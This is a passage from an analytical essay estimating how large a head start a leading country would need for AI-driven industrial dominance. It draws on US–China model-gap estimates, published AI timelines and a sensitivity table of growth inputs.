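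The gap then seems to have narrowed and widened again within the year. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by September.

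In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months. It attributed this to American rules that had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and to American developers' improved defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

However, Stanford's AI Index called the gap between US and Chinese AI "effectively closed" in 2026 because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, and the true gap may be longer than comparisons of released models suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the Chinese company Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI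 and Anthropic wait for months and very likely have far better models in-house.

A seven-month head start would give only a small advantage in an industrial race between equals. The final margin would be 1.2 in the slow case, 1.5 in the fast case and 1.8 in the very fast case. Even a 14-month head start, the longest gap Epoch AI found, would give a margin of only 3.4 in the very fast case.

A follower may not need to build its own model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If someone openly released a human-level model, any country with enough chips could start with it. But companies and governments might stop such releases as AI approached human level. A lead can also last much longer than recent ones have, and according to DW, China was once up to five years behind the United States in top-tier AI.

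The leader's head start in industry could also be longer than its lead in models, because the follower still has to develop working robots and learn to run factories with them. Physical technology has usually spread more slowly than software. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in December 1906, and Germany commissioned its first ship of the same type almost three years later. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

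For his model of economic dominance, Sytsma used the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% of people to 50%. He also used building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. These times can't simply be added to the head start, because the leader has to build its plants too and the changeover model already includes construction lags. A follower country that expected automation could even build power stations and machine-tool plants before its own models were ready, since they are useful with or without AI.

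A head start of one to three years therefore seems plausible if the follower has trouble with robots or chips, and one of less than a year if it does not. A four-year head start would require conditions like those of the early nuclear monopoly, when the leader kept its methods secret and the follower started from a weaker industrial base.

### Published timelines

The best-known forecasts of rapid dominance assume superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and far surpass them before 2030. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. His spending forecast has held up well. As Sytsma notes, he expected AI investment to rise towards $1 trillion a year by 2027, and companies were already spending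 almost that much on infrastructure in 2026. His claim about military advantage remains untested, and current leads are shorter than the one to three years he described.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in 2025, has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027 and new factories on course to make a million robots a month by mid-2028. The software part is roughly on schedule. The scenario had AI making algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and METR later estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, although the two measures differ. Robot production is much further behind. Factories installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025, and manufacturers shipped, by the highest count, about 7,000 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026. Combined output would have to rise more than fifteenfold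 in about two years to reach a million a month.

Growth is slower in forecasts that don't assume superintelligence. Binder expects electricity output to double about four years after full automation and again two years later, which is close to the slow case. Forethought notes that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. It tentatively expects a doubling time of about one year once there is plentiful AI labour, which need not be smarter than people.

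Sytsma assumes an intelligence explosion to get his ten-year average for a hundredfold income gap. He also says a decisive economic advantage does not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone, so his dates are not forecasts of military dominance. None of these sources gives a date for military dominance through scale alone.

### What moves the answer most

Turning the margin formula around gives the head start a leader needs, where M is the required margin, d the doubling time after the changeover and R the follower's relative starting size:

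d × log2(M × R).

The first three rows of the table each change one input from a baseline in which output doubles every year and equal rivals need 3.3 years for a tenfold margin. The other rows show what affects the date when the leader's electricity output quadruples. In the rows for construction lag and saving, everything else is as in the slow case. In the rows for running hours and the cost of robots, the economy reinvests everything and has no construction lag. When the cost of robots varies, plants run as many hours as they do now.

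| Input | Range | Head start needed, years | Years until output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time after the changeover | 8 months to 2.3 years | 2.2 to 7.6 | – |
| Margin needed | 3 to 50 | 1.6 to 5.6 | – |
| Follower's starting size | Half to twice the leader's | 2.3 to 4.3 | – |
| Construction lag | None to one year | – | 4.5 to 8.4 |
| Share of output saved | As much as possible to 30% | – | 6.0 to 8.5 |
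| Running hours | Round the clock to today's hours | – | 3.8 to 6.2 |
| Cost of robots and computing | Nothing to the central estimate | – | 5.8 to 6.2 |

The length of the head start the leader needs depends most on the growth rate after the changeover, then on the margin it needs, and then on the follower's size. Slow construction delays the whole sequence most. Going from free labour to the central cost of robots and computing delays it least, by about five months.

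If one task in five could be done only by people, that would set a fivefold limit. In the fast case, a leader with a two-year head start would reach this limit after a little over four years, with a margin of 2.7, and the follower would catch up two years later.

The starting date is more uncertain than anything in the table. Binder points out that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a delay of a few years in putting it to use a rounding error by comparison. That is fair when estimating dates, but in a race, a country that takes a year longer than its rival to get AI working in its factories loses more time than now separates American and Chinese models.
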